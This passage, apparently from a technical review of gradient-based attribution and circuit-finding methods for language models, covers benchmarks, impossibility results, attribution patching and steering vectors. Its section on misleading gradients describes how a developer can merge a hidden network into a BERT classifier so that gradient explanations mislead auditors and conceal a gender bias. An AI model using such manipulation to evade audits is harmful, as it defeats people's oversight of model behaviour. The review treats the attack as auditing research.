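| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit splits the logit into contributions from each block and traces the attention blocks' contributions back to tokens, but not those of the feed-forward blocks.

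AttnLRP performed best on both Llama models tested, and ALTI-Logit performed best on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the architectures share most of their components. Gradient × input did no better than chance on GPT-2 small. Given these results, success on an old model is not a good enough reason to choose a method for a new one.

The outcome also depends on the measure and on the quality of the reference answers. Gradient × input came first on a measure that required positive scores for the subject's tokens and zero or negative scores for all others, but its result of about 0.5 was the same as that of random scores. An earlier benchmark had treated the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to a different subject. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's result on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure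 of how highly the subject ranked.

A faithful method could fail Yin and Neubig's grammar test, because the model may not use the word a grammarian would point to. In "These keys are", for example, the model could predict a plural verb from "these" alone.

### Planting a shortcut

A stronger test controls what the model learns. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes planting a shortcut in a text classifier's training data and checking whether attribution methods find it. One could, for example, add a made-up token only to positive film reviews. If the trained classifier then labels negative reviews positive when the token is added, it has learned the shortcut, and a good method should give that token the highest score.

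Unlike grammar, the middle check gives evidence about what the model uses. In these experiments, some configurations that researchers had dismissed as inferior found shortcuts better than supposedly superior ones. A configuration includes choices such as how to reduce a gradient vector to one number, so one can't tell much about how well a method will work from its name alone.

A single planted token that always predicts the label is simpler than most of what a language model learns, so a method that finds it might still miss a pattern spread over several ordinary words. Testing with a planted token also requires training a new model. For a large model, that usually means fine-tuning a copy, and a method's success on the copy is only indirect evidence that it works on the original.

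### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) sets a much weaker requirement. An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model has learned, so it should change if random numbers replace the learned weights. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. For a deep network, one compares the scores before and after randomising all the weights, successive layers cumulatively, or a single layer. A second test compares the original model's scores with those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

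According to the 2024 review by Wang and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the methods whose maps hardly depended on the weights. Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass so that only positive values get through each ReLU. Its maps can look convincing because they mostly trace edges in the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, in image classifiers, every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the randomisation.

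*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. If a photograph contains one object, a trained model and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, since there is little else to highlight. The paper used images with two objects and trained the model on a task that depends on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the random one. The test's result therefore depends on the task as well as the method.

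Failing the test on a suitable task is a good reason to reject a method, but passing proves little. Reversing the sign of every score from a method that passes would not change the correlation between its scores before and after randomisation, so the reversed method would pass too.

### The impossibility theorem

Experiments can show only that a method failed on particular models, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and the SHAP family of Shapley methods. Linear here means that when a model sums a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

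The theorem concerns questions about what happens near the actual input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. A single feature is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

- Model A rises steadily by 0.5 per unit.
- Model B rises to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls by 0.5 per unit.

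IG gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, because complete scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline. But increasing x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The plain gradient reflects this difference, since it is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's decision as a hypothesis test, in which a rule uses the scores to decide whether the output is rising or falling. For any such rule, the worst success rate on rising models plus the worst success rate on falling models can't exceed 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. This is because some rising model and some falling model share the same scores, so the rule must give the same answer for both. Two models can also behave identically near the input and have different scores.

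The proof has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The second is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions such as A and B, which is true of ordinary neural networks. The proof covers continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs that take more than a few values.

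The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't let a user infer local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe this result too broadly when they say that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since IG satisfies both of these properties.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that IG is no better than chance on a typical trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing failures on average over a set of random polynomials and on eight datasets, but those datasets were images and tables, not text. Anyone who relies on IG for a local question still needs a reason to think that their model isn't like B.

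Another objection is that people who apply IG to text rarely care about small changes to an embedding and want to know what a word contributed compared with its absence. With one feature, IG measures exactly this, since a score of 1 is how much the output would fall if x returned to the baseline. The measurement is no longer exact with several features, because IG splits the credit for a product between its factors, while removing either factor removes the whole product.

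Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the question, then answering it directly by changing the feature many times within the range of interest and running the model on each version. For a language model, this could mean trying 20 replacements for one word, which takes 20 forward passes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. ("Complete" here means that the ranking covers every pair of features, and doesn't refer to sums.) If two words always appear together, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally good one on the second. Faithful rankings of the two models must then differ, so they aren't stable. This matters little for explaining one fixed model, but it is a problem for drawing conclusions about a task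 from a single model's scores.

### Misleading gradients by design

Two models can also make almost identical predictions but have very different gradients. For example, the function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, while the slope of x is always 1.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, exploited this in BERT classifiers. They trained a small second network, called a FACADE model, to give nearly equal outputs for every class while having large gradients on chosen tokens. They then added its outputs to those of the original classifier. Because this adds about the same amount to every class, the original model still determines the predictions, but the second network dominates the gradients. To hide the second network, they merged it with the original layer by layer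 into one network with the same structure as a standard large BERT.

The merger barely changed accuracy on film reviews (92.7% before, 92.8% after), and 99% of the predictions were identical. But the share of reviews in which the first word had the highest gradient × input score rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. SmoothGrad did no better, with the share rising from 7.9% to 98.3%.

IG barely changed, from 2.2% to 2.8%. Wang and colleagues explain this by implementation invariance, since two models with nearly the same outputs should get nearly the same IG scores. But when they also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, the first word had the highest IG score in 47.8% of reviews.

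In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians using biographies with few female surgeons and few male physicians, to make it more likely to rely on gender. They report that the manipulation could conceal this bias from someone examining the gradients.

The attack requires control of the model's weights, so the realistic attacker is a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. The attack doesn't show that ordinary training produces such gradients. The gradients are correct in the strict sense, because the merged model is very sensitive to tiny changes in the first word's embedding, but that sensitivity has almost nothing to do with how the model classifies real sentences.

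### Choosing a method

No method does best on every test, so the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen without this sentence? | Remove or replace it and run the model | Altered text may be unnatural |
| Which of many tokens would matter most if removed singly? | CP-LRP, then ablate the top few | Evidence from BERT classifiers, and weak on long reviews |
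| Why this word and not that one? | AttnLRP on Llama models, ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, with a logit difference as the target | Evidence from verb agreement only |
| Would a very small change raise the output? | Plain gradient | Says little about replacing a word |
| How does the change from a baseline divide among the inputs? | IG, with more than one baseline | Doesn't predict the effect of further changes |
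| Does the model rely on a suspected shortcut? | Change the shortcut directly | Only tests shortcuts someone has thought of |

Planted shortcuts are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, because they show which method is most likely to find something unexpected in a similar model. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should rely mainly on ablation, since a developer can manipulate gradients without changing the model's predictions.

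Running random scores through the same test is worthwhile for any of these uses. On Llama-3.1-70B, that comparison alone showed that IG's score of 0.366 on the removal measure was no evidence of faithfulness.

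## How are gradients used to score the parts inside a model?

Token scores show which words a prediction depends on, but not where in the model those words take effect. To find out, researchers score attention heads, feed-forward blocks and individual neurons, or the connections between them. They judge these scores against activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with the value it takes on another prompt. Because the model produces that value itself, patching avoids the problem that zeroed embeddings cause in deletion tests. But every part at every token position needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

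### Attribution patching

Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", with the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" as the target f. Let a be one part's activation on the France prompt and a′ its activation on the Italy prompt. Copying a′ into the France run changes the target by

Δ = f(a′) − f(a)

With g as the gradient of f at a, the first-order approximation gives

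Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Attribution patching uses this estimate to score every part of the model in three passes. One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every part, and one backward pass through the France run gives every g.

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the France prompt and (0, 2) on the Italy prompt, and its gradient is (1.5, −0.5). The difference between the outputs is (−2, 1), so the estimate is (−2 × 1.5) + (1 × −0.5) = −3.5. If "Paris" originally leads by 4 logits, patching this head should cut the lead to about 0.5.

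The score depends on the pair of prompts. A head that detects that the prompt is about a capital has the same output on both, so it scores zero however large its gradient is. Finding that head requires a different second prompt, such as "The currency of France is".

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching for language models in 2022, although papers from 2016 and 2017 had used the same approximation on other networks. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter, ranking the parts by the size of the estimate and then running true patching on those at the top. This means they never check a part whose estimate is far too low, whereas an estimate that is too high only adds one unnecessary run.

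### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses in open research models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Attribution patching can underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. If patching changes a single key, the attention weight on that key's position is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the position's matching score relative to the others. If z falls from 6 on the original prompt to −2 with the patched key, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. If the target rises by 5 per unit of weight, patching lowers it by 4.4. But attribution patching uses the slope at z = 6, which is only 0.0025, so it predicts a drop of 0.1. Recomputing the attention weight with the patched key or query, and using the gradient only from the weight onwards, gives the correct drop of 4.4 here. Doing this for every query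 and key takes less computation than two forward runs.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a part raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01. GradDrop corrects for this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model, zeroing the gradient of the part's own layer gives an estimate of 0, zeroing the later layer's gives 10, and zeroing any of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 rather than 12, because the part's own layer always gives 0, and gets 0.92. The close match to the true effect is luck, but the part now ranks high enough to be checked.

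The method with both repairs is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes each needed to find and verify the parts with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, such as patching random groups of parts, and the repairs found more of the parts it missed. The softmax repair accounted for most of the gain on attention. GradDrop's extra passes hurt its score on their summary measure of compute, and it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

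Either repair can still miss parts that matter, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-scoring parts. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

### Scoring connections

In 2023 Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between parts to help explain how they work together, something a list of important heads doesn't show. Because the residual stream is a sum, a single later part can be given the patched version of an earlier output while everything else receives the original. EAP estimates the effect of this change by multiplying the sender's activation difference by the gradient at the receiver's input.

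Suppose the head in the France example sends its output to a later head, a feed-forward block and the final logits, where the gradients are (0.4, −0.2), (1.0, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.1). The dot products of these gradients with the difference of (−2, 1) give the connections scores of −1.0, −2.2 and −0.3. The scores add up to −3.5, the head's own score, so EAP shows how that score divides among the connections. The same three passes are enough to score every connection, although the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that researchers select as responsible for a behaviour.

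EAP still relies on the gradient at one point. In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG, which instead averages the gradient at several points on a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. In the saturated attention example, if the matching score moves evenly from −2 to 6, the slopes at −2, −0.4, 1.2, 2.8 and 4.4 average 0.118. The predicted drop is then 4.7, much closer to the true 4.4 than the original estimate of 0.1. Each step changes the whole prompt at once, so the same few extra passes score every part of the model. As with ordinary IG, the intermediate inputs are unlike real text.

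### Relevance patching

Normalisation causes another kind of error. Suppose a step divides a two-entry vector by its length, and the target is the first entry of the result. Patching replaces (3, 0) with (0, 3), and the target falls from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (3, 0) is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. Holding the length fixed at 3 gives a gradient of (1/3, 0) and a predicted change of −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exact because the patched vector has the same length. Holding the length fixed can also make the prediction worse. If patching stretched the vector to (6, 0), the target would stay at 1, as the plain gradient predicts, but the fixed-length gradient would predict a rise of 1.

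In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to whole models. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with one from a backward pass under LRP rules, so it still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In their main test, they used the LRP rules for normalisation and activation functions, split relevance equally in gated feed-forward blocks, and left attention unmodified.

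The test used 100 pairs of prompts from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary", and the paired prompt swaps the names. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the results of true activation patching:

| Model | Residual stream: plain | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: plain | Attention: RelP | Feed-forward: plain | Feed-forward: RelP |
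|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Across eight models, RelP agreed with true patching better than attribution patching did in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. The gains on feed-forward blocks are large enough that attribution patching looks like a poor choice there. But the results come from one task, and on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations with true patching were only 0.55 to 0.62. Anyone using RelP on a model of that size or larger should check a sample of its scores by patching.

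### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of plain attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. On IOI, the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects was 15–22% of the range of true effects. It was 7–44% on a task about which of two numbers is greater, and 42–69% on factual recall. The error on IOI, the task researchers have studied most, is therefore a poor guide to the error on other tasks.

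Even on IOI, attribution patching can miss important parts. It underestimated the effect of one head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when its true effect ranked 7th.

Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, rather than from the nonlinear function next to the patched part. The curvature of that function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole target. Correcting only for the nearest nonlinearity can therefore leave much of the error in place.

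Zhang and Wang propose adding the next term of the approximation. If d = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to a, then

Δ ≈ d · g + ½ d · (Hd)

If f(a) = a² and a goes from 1 to 2, the gradient predicts a rise of 2 and the second term adds the missing 1. A second term that is large relative to the first is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. On Pythia-410M, flagging parts where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all parts, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

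The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, by between 4% and 92%. The paper's text cites reductions of 72–90% for attention heads, but only one of the combinations in its main results had a reduction that large. In the remaining case, the patch was so large that the correction more than doubled the error, though splitting the patch into five steps fixed this.

The correction may not save any computation. Computing Hd takes an additional backward pass for each part, because handling all the parts together would mix their effects. True patching is exact and takes less computation, with one forward run per part. Zhang and Wang's measurements of where attribution patching fails are a bigger contribution than their substitute for checking the suspect parts directly.

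### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which avoid the approximation by replacing the model's feed-forward blocks with a separately trained network called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, resemble SAE latents.

For a given prompt, the replacement model also includes error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real blocks. It fixes every attention weight and normalisation divisor at its value from the original run. Between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so a feature's direct effect on the input to a later feature is

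(activation of the earlier feature) × (fixed weight between the two)

Suppose a "France" feature has an activation of 4, and a head passes its output on with an attention weight of 0.8. If the other weights on the route multiply to 0.5 and normalisation divides by 2, the direct effect on a "say Paris" feature is 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.8. Halving the "France" feature would halve this effect exactly. Each feature has a nonlinear threshold, but the graph treats every feature as a separate node, so a direct effect never passes through a threshold.

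The effects are exact only for the replacement model on that prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that information about France reached the last position, but not why a head attended to "France". CP-LRP has the same limitation. Part of the effect can also pass through the error terms, which leaves that part unexplained. Researchers have to change the features in the original model and look at the output to find out whether a path in the graph matters in that model.

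### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for comparing ways of finding circuits. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The test keeps the parts in a circuit as they are and patches everything else from a second prompt. If m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to the second prompt, a circuit's faithfulness is

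f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

An f of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The test computes f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. Circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. The performance ratio is the average of f, so higher is better.

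Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results on test data that entrants couldn't see. These are some of the circuit-model distances:

| Scores | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
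| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

All three gradient methods are far better than chance, but averaging gradients doesn't reliably help. EAP-IG with a path between inputs had a smaller distance than EAP in four of the 11 combinations of task and model, a larger one in three and the same in four. But it had a higher performance ratio in all 11. On IOI with Gemma-2 2B, its ratio was 3.20, compared with 1.29 for EAP. A circuit's ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that oppose the right answer, so this measure rewards finding helpful parts rather than describing the whole model.

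The benchmark also includes a small model that its developers trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EAP scored 0.73 at identifying the circuit's true connections, compared with 0.44 for random scores. EAP-IG scored 0.71 with a path between inputs and 0.81 with a path between activations.

Entrants improved some results by combining methods. Averaging four methods raised the performance ratio on IOI with GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between data samples and used a different procedure to assemble the circuit from the rest. This matched or slightly improved on EAP-IG in most cases, but its distance on the colour questions with Llama was 0.45, five times that of plain EAP.

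These results don't include RelP, and a method that does well on one measure can do poorly on another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) presents GIM, which changes the gradients of the softmax and normalisation. GIM is meant for cases where an influential attention score gets a gradient near zero because attention can shift to another position with similar information. The paper reports state-of-the-art results in locating circuits. But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of individual parts, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

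### Do circuits belong to their tasks?

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without being consistent across examples or specific to that behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task and whether removing them damages that task more than others. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, colour questions and two sets of science questions. They scored each model's parts with EAP-IG or RelP on 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as every part that scored in the top 10% on at least half of those examples.

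They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons. "Recurrence" in the table is the median share of an example's list that belonged to the task's circuit. "Specificity" is the accuracy lost on a task when they zeroed its own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost when they zeroed another task's circuit.

| Parts | Method | Recurrence | Specificity (percentage points) |
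|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable, but removing one damages other tasks about as much as its own. Removing a neuron circuit damages its own task much more than others, but the circuit includes only a small fraction of the neurons that matter on any given example. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits of SAE latents behaved much like neuron circuits.

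Some of the stability comes from the size of the parts. Gemma-2 2B has 234 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 parts. On addition, EAP-IG filled nearly all of these places with feed-forward blocks. The model has only 26 of those blocks, so lists made up almost entirely of them have to overlap, whatever the task. This can't explain the low specificity in the Llama models, where attention heads made up about two thirds of a typical circuit.

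Addition was an exception to the general overlap between circuits. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks that addition didn't share with the other task in a pair, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI, however, didn't change accuracy on that task.

The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A claim that certain heads and blocks are "the circuit" for a task therefore needs support from more than one scoring method and a test of what else breaks when they are removed.

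## Can scores on input tokens be turned into a steering vector?

A token score applies to one prompt, but a steering vector has to work on prompts that nobody has scored. One way to turn scores into a vector is to remove the high-scoring tokens and record how the model's activations change. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) builds a steering method on this idea, and a revised version appeared at ACL in July 2026.

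### From scores to a direction

GrAInS starts with 50 prompts, each paired with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, these are a true answer and a misleading one. The method has five steps:

1. Use IG to score the prompt's tokens, with a contrastive target: the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one.
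2. Select the k tokens with the most positive scores and the k with the most negative. For text, k is 3. For prompts with images, it is 20.
3. Replace the positive tokens with the baseline and rerun the model, then do the same for the negative tokens.
4. At every layer, subtract the last token's activation in each altered run from its activation in the original run. This gives two shifts, δ⁺ and δ⁻.
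5. At every layer, find the first principal component of the 50 δ⁺ shifts and of the 50 δ⁻ shifts. This is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Calling the two components v⁺ and v⁻, the steering vector is v = v⁺ − v⁻.

GrAInS uses gradients only in the first step. It computes the vector from ordinary forward runs, so errors in the IG scores affect the vector only if they change which tokens GrAInS selects. Masking any tokens disturbs the prompt, and the subtraction in the last step can cancel some of the disturbance common to both shifts.

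When the model answers a new prompt, the software adds v to the activation h at every position in every layer, then restores the original length:

new h = (h + λv) × |h| / |h + λv|

where λ is the steering strength. If h is (3, 4) and λv is (5, 2), the sum is (8, 6), which has a length of 10. The original length was 5, so the result is (4, 3). Steering turns the activation without making it longer.

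GrAInS computes no attributions for a new prompt, and it adds the same vector at every position. Nguyen and colleagues describe these interventions as sensitive to individual tokens, but this is true only of how GrAInS builds the vector.

### Which way does the vector point?

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) describe the data equally well, and software may return either. Suppose the intended components are v⁺ = (1, 0) and v⁻ = (0, 1), so that v = v⁺ − v⁻ = (1, −1). If both signs flip, v becomes (−1, 1), which steers towards the dispreferred answers. If only the sign of v⁻ flips, v becomes (1, 1), which is at right angles to the intended direction.

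The paper doesn't state how GrAInS fixes the signs. Trying negative strengths on held-out examples could reveal that the whole vector is reversed, but changing the strength can't turn (1, 1) into (1, −1). The paper also describes v as pointing from desirable to undesirable behaviour, although GrAInS adds it to make the behaviour more desirable.

A related problem is that most software subtracts the average before computing principal components. If four shifts are (5, 1), (5, −1), (5, 2) and (5, −2), their average is (5, 0). After subtraction, only the second entry varies, so the first component is (0, 1) and misses the direction that all four shifts share. Nguyen and colleagues report that the first component explains 70–90% of the variance, but this is evidence of a shared direction only if they did not subtract the average.

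Anyone reimplementing GrAInS could avoid both problems by keeping the average and flipping the sign of any component whose dot product with the average shift is negative. The gains on held-out questions suggest that the signs were correct in the published experiments.

### Results on text and images

The main rivals are contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between activations for desirable and undesirable answers, and in-context vectors (ICV), which also restores the activation's length. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights. FaithEval tests whether a model sticks to the supplied text when that text is misleading, and MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

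| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama | FaithEval, Llama | MMLU, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen | FaithEval, Qwen | MMLU, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 68.00 | 69.27 | 51.41 | 59.89 | 74.58 |
| LoRA | 40.67 | 69.93 | 67.69 | 56.87 | 64.96 | 72.17 |
| ICV | 39.67 | 68.65 | 69.18 | 53.06 | 63.64 | 74.41 |
| CAA | 44.62 | 69.32 | 51.49 | 56.74 | 62.21 | 62.91 |
| GrAInS | 47.37 | 70.94 | 69.15 | 59.85 | 64.77 | 74.29 |

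On TruthfulQA with Llama, GrAInS gained 13.22 percentage points, 2.75 more than CAA. The difference was much larger on MMLU, where CAA lost 17.78 points and GrAInS lost 0.12. LoRA did slightly better than GrAInS on FaithEval with Qwen, and ICV kept slightly more of the MMLU score on both models.

Some of GrAInS's advantage over CAA on MMLU comes from restoring the activation's length, which has nothing to do with attribution. Without that step, GrAInS scored 70.65 with Qwen, so the step accounts for 3.64 of the 11.38 points between the two methods. Applying the same step to CAA would have made the comparison fairer.

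GrAInS's lead on TruthfulQA was also smaller when Llama wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list. Nguyen and colleagues counted how often the wording of Llama's answer was closer to a true reference answer than to a false one. GrAInS scored 47.91%, compared with 46.81% for LoRA and 46.52% for CAA.

On MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination in answers about images, GrAInS cut the hallucination rate from 0.624 to 0.514 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, the lowest rate of any method tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it cut the rate from 0.523 to 0.473, but LoRA (0.461) and the steering method SHARP (0.465) did better. These figures conflict with the claim in the paper's text that GrAInS had the lowest rate on all three models.

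GrAInS scored highest for all three models on SPA-VL, a safety test that counts how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The attribution target measures the difference between these same two probabilities, so the test suits GrAInS. When LLaVA wrote its own answers to SPA-VL questions, LoRA and ICT, another steering method, both beat GrAInS.

A vector built from Toxigen, a dataset about toxic language, lowered Qwen's toxicity score on a different dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, from 4.18 to 1.15, compared with 2.89 for CAA. This is better evidence that the vector captures a general behaviour than a result on the same dataset would be. Building a vector from the 50 TruthfulQA examples took about 96 seconds on one GPU, and using it slowed generation by less than 4%.

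### How much do the scores contribute?

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with other ways of choosing the tokens to mask:

| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 |
| Random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 |
| IG | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 |

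(The paper's main results give 51.19 for Toxigen without steering, so the gain there is either about 10 or about 13 points.)

Random tokens produced about a third of the gain on TruthfulQA. This is odd because two random sets of tokens are interchangeable, so the difference between their components shouldn't point towards true answers. Perhaps almost any disturbance, at a well-chosen strength, moves Llama away from some of its usual mistakes.

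The other two thirds depend on choosing the right tokens. With plain gradients, GrAInS did worse than CAA, which doesn't select tokens, and with SmoothGrad it was 0.44 points ahead. IG beat SmoothGrad by an average of 1.58 points on the three tasks, though SmoothGrad did slightly better on FaithEval. The paper gives no error bars, so it's uncertain which of the two is better.

The table also can't show that IG does better because it averages gradients along a path. The paper defines the plain gradient and SmoothGrad without the multiplication by the token's distance from the baseline, so they differ from IG in two ways. Testing gradient × input would separate the effects of these two differences, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't include it.

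Nguyen and colleagues used only five integration steps for text, well below the usual 20 to 300, so the scores may not add up to the right total. This matters less for GrAInS because it uses only the few tokens at each end of the ranking. They also checked the selection by masking tokens. Masking the most negative ones shifted both models towards the preferred answer, and masking the most positive ones did the opposite, so five steps were enough to get the signs right on average.

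Taking the principal component of the shifts may matter as much as selecting the tokens. When GrAInS averaged the shifts instead, its TruthfulQA score with Qwen fell from 59.85 to 56.17, just below CAA's 56.74. On SPA-VL, however, the averaged version still beat CAA by 2.43 points.

### Moving relevance while the model answers

When GrAInS fails, the answer usually stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this happens because GrAInS steers every prompt with the same strength. Computing new attributions for each answer avoids a fixed vector but takes far more computation.

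*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) turns scores on input tokens into a steering vector for models that answer questions about images or sound. An encoder in these models turns the image or recording into tokens that enter the language model alongside the text. Allouche and Keshet suspected that the models hallucinate when they rely too much on the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens received only about 10% of the relevance on a sample of 100 questions.

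Their method, LIME (unrelated to the older explanation method of that name), adjusts the attention keys and values in every layer before the model produces each token. It first uses AttnLRP to compute every input token's relevance to the next token's logit. If Rᵢ is the relevance of token i, its share is

sᵢ = exp(Rᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(Rₖ / τ)

with τ set to 0.1. The loss is the average of −log sᵢ over the image tokens, plus a penalty for changing the next-token probabilities. Suppose two image tokens have a relevance of 0.1 each and a text token has 0.3. The image tokens' shares are 0.11 each, and the loss without the penalty is 2.24. If the relevance moves to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, their shares rise to 0.42 and the loss falls to 0.86.

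LIME takes up to seven gradient steps to reduce the loss and discards the adjustments after each token. Relevance depends on derivatives, so each step requires derivatives of derivatives.

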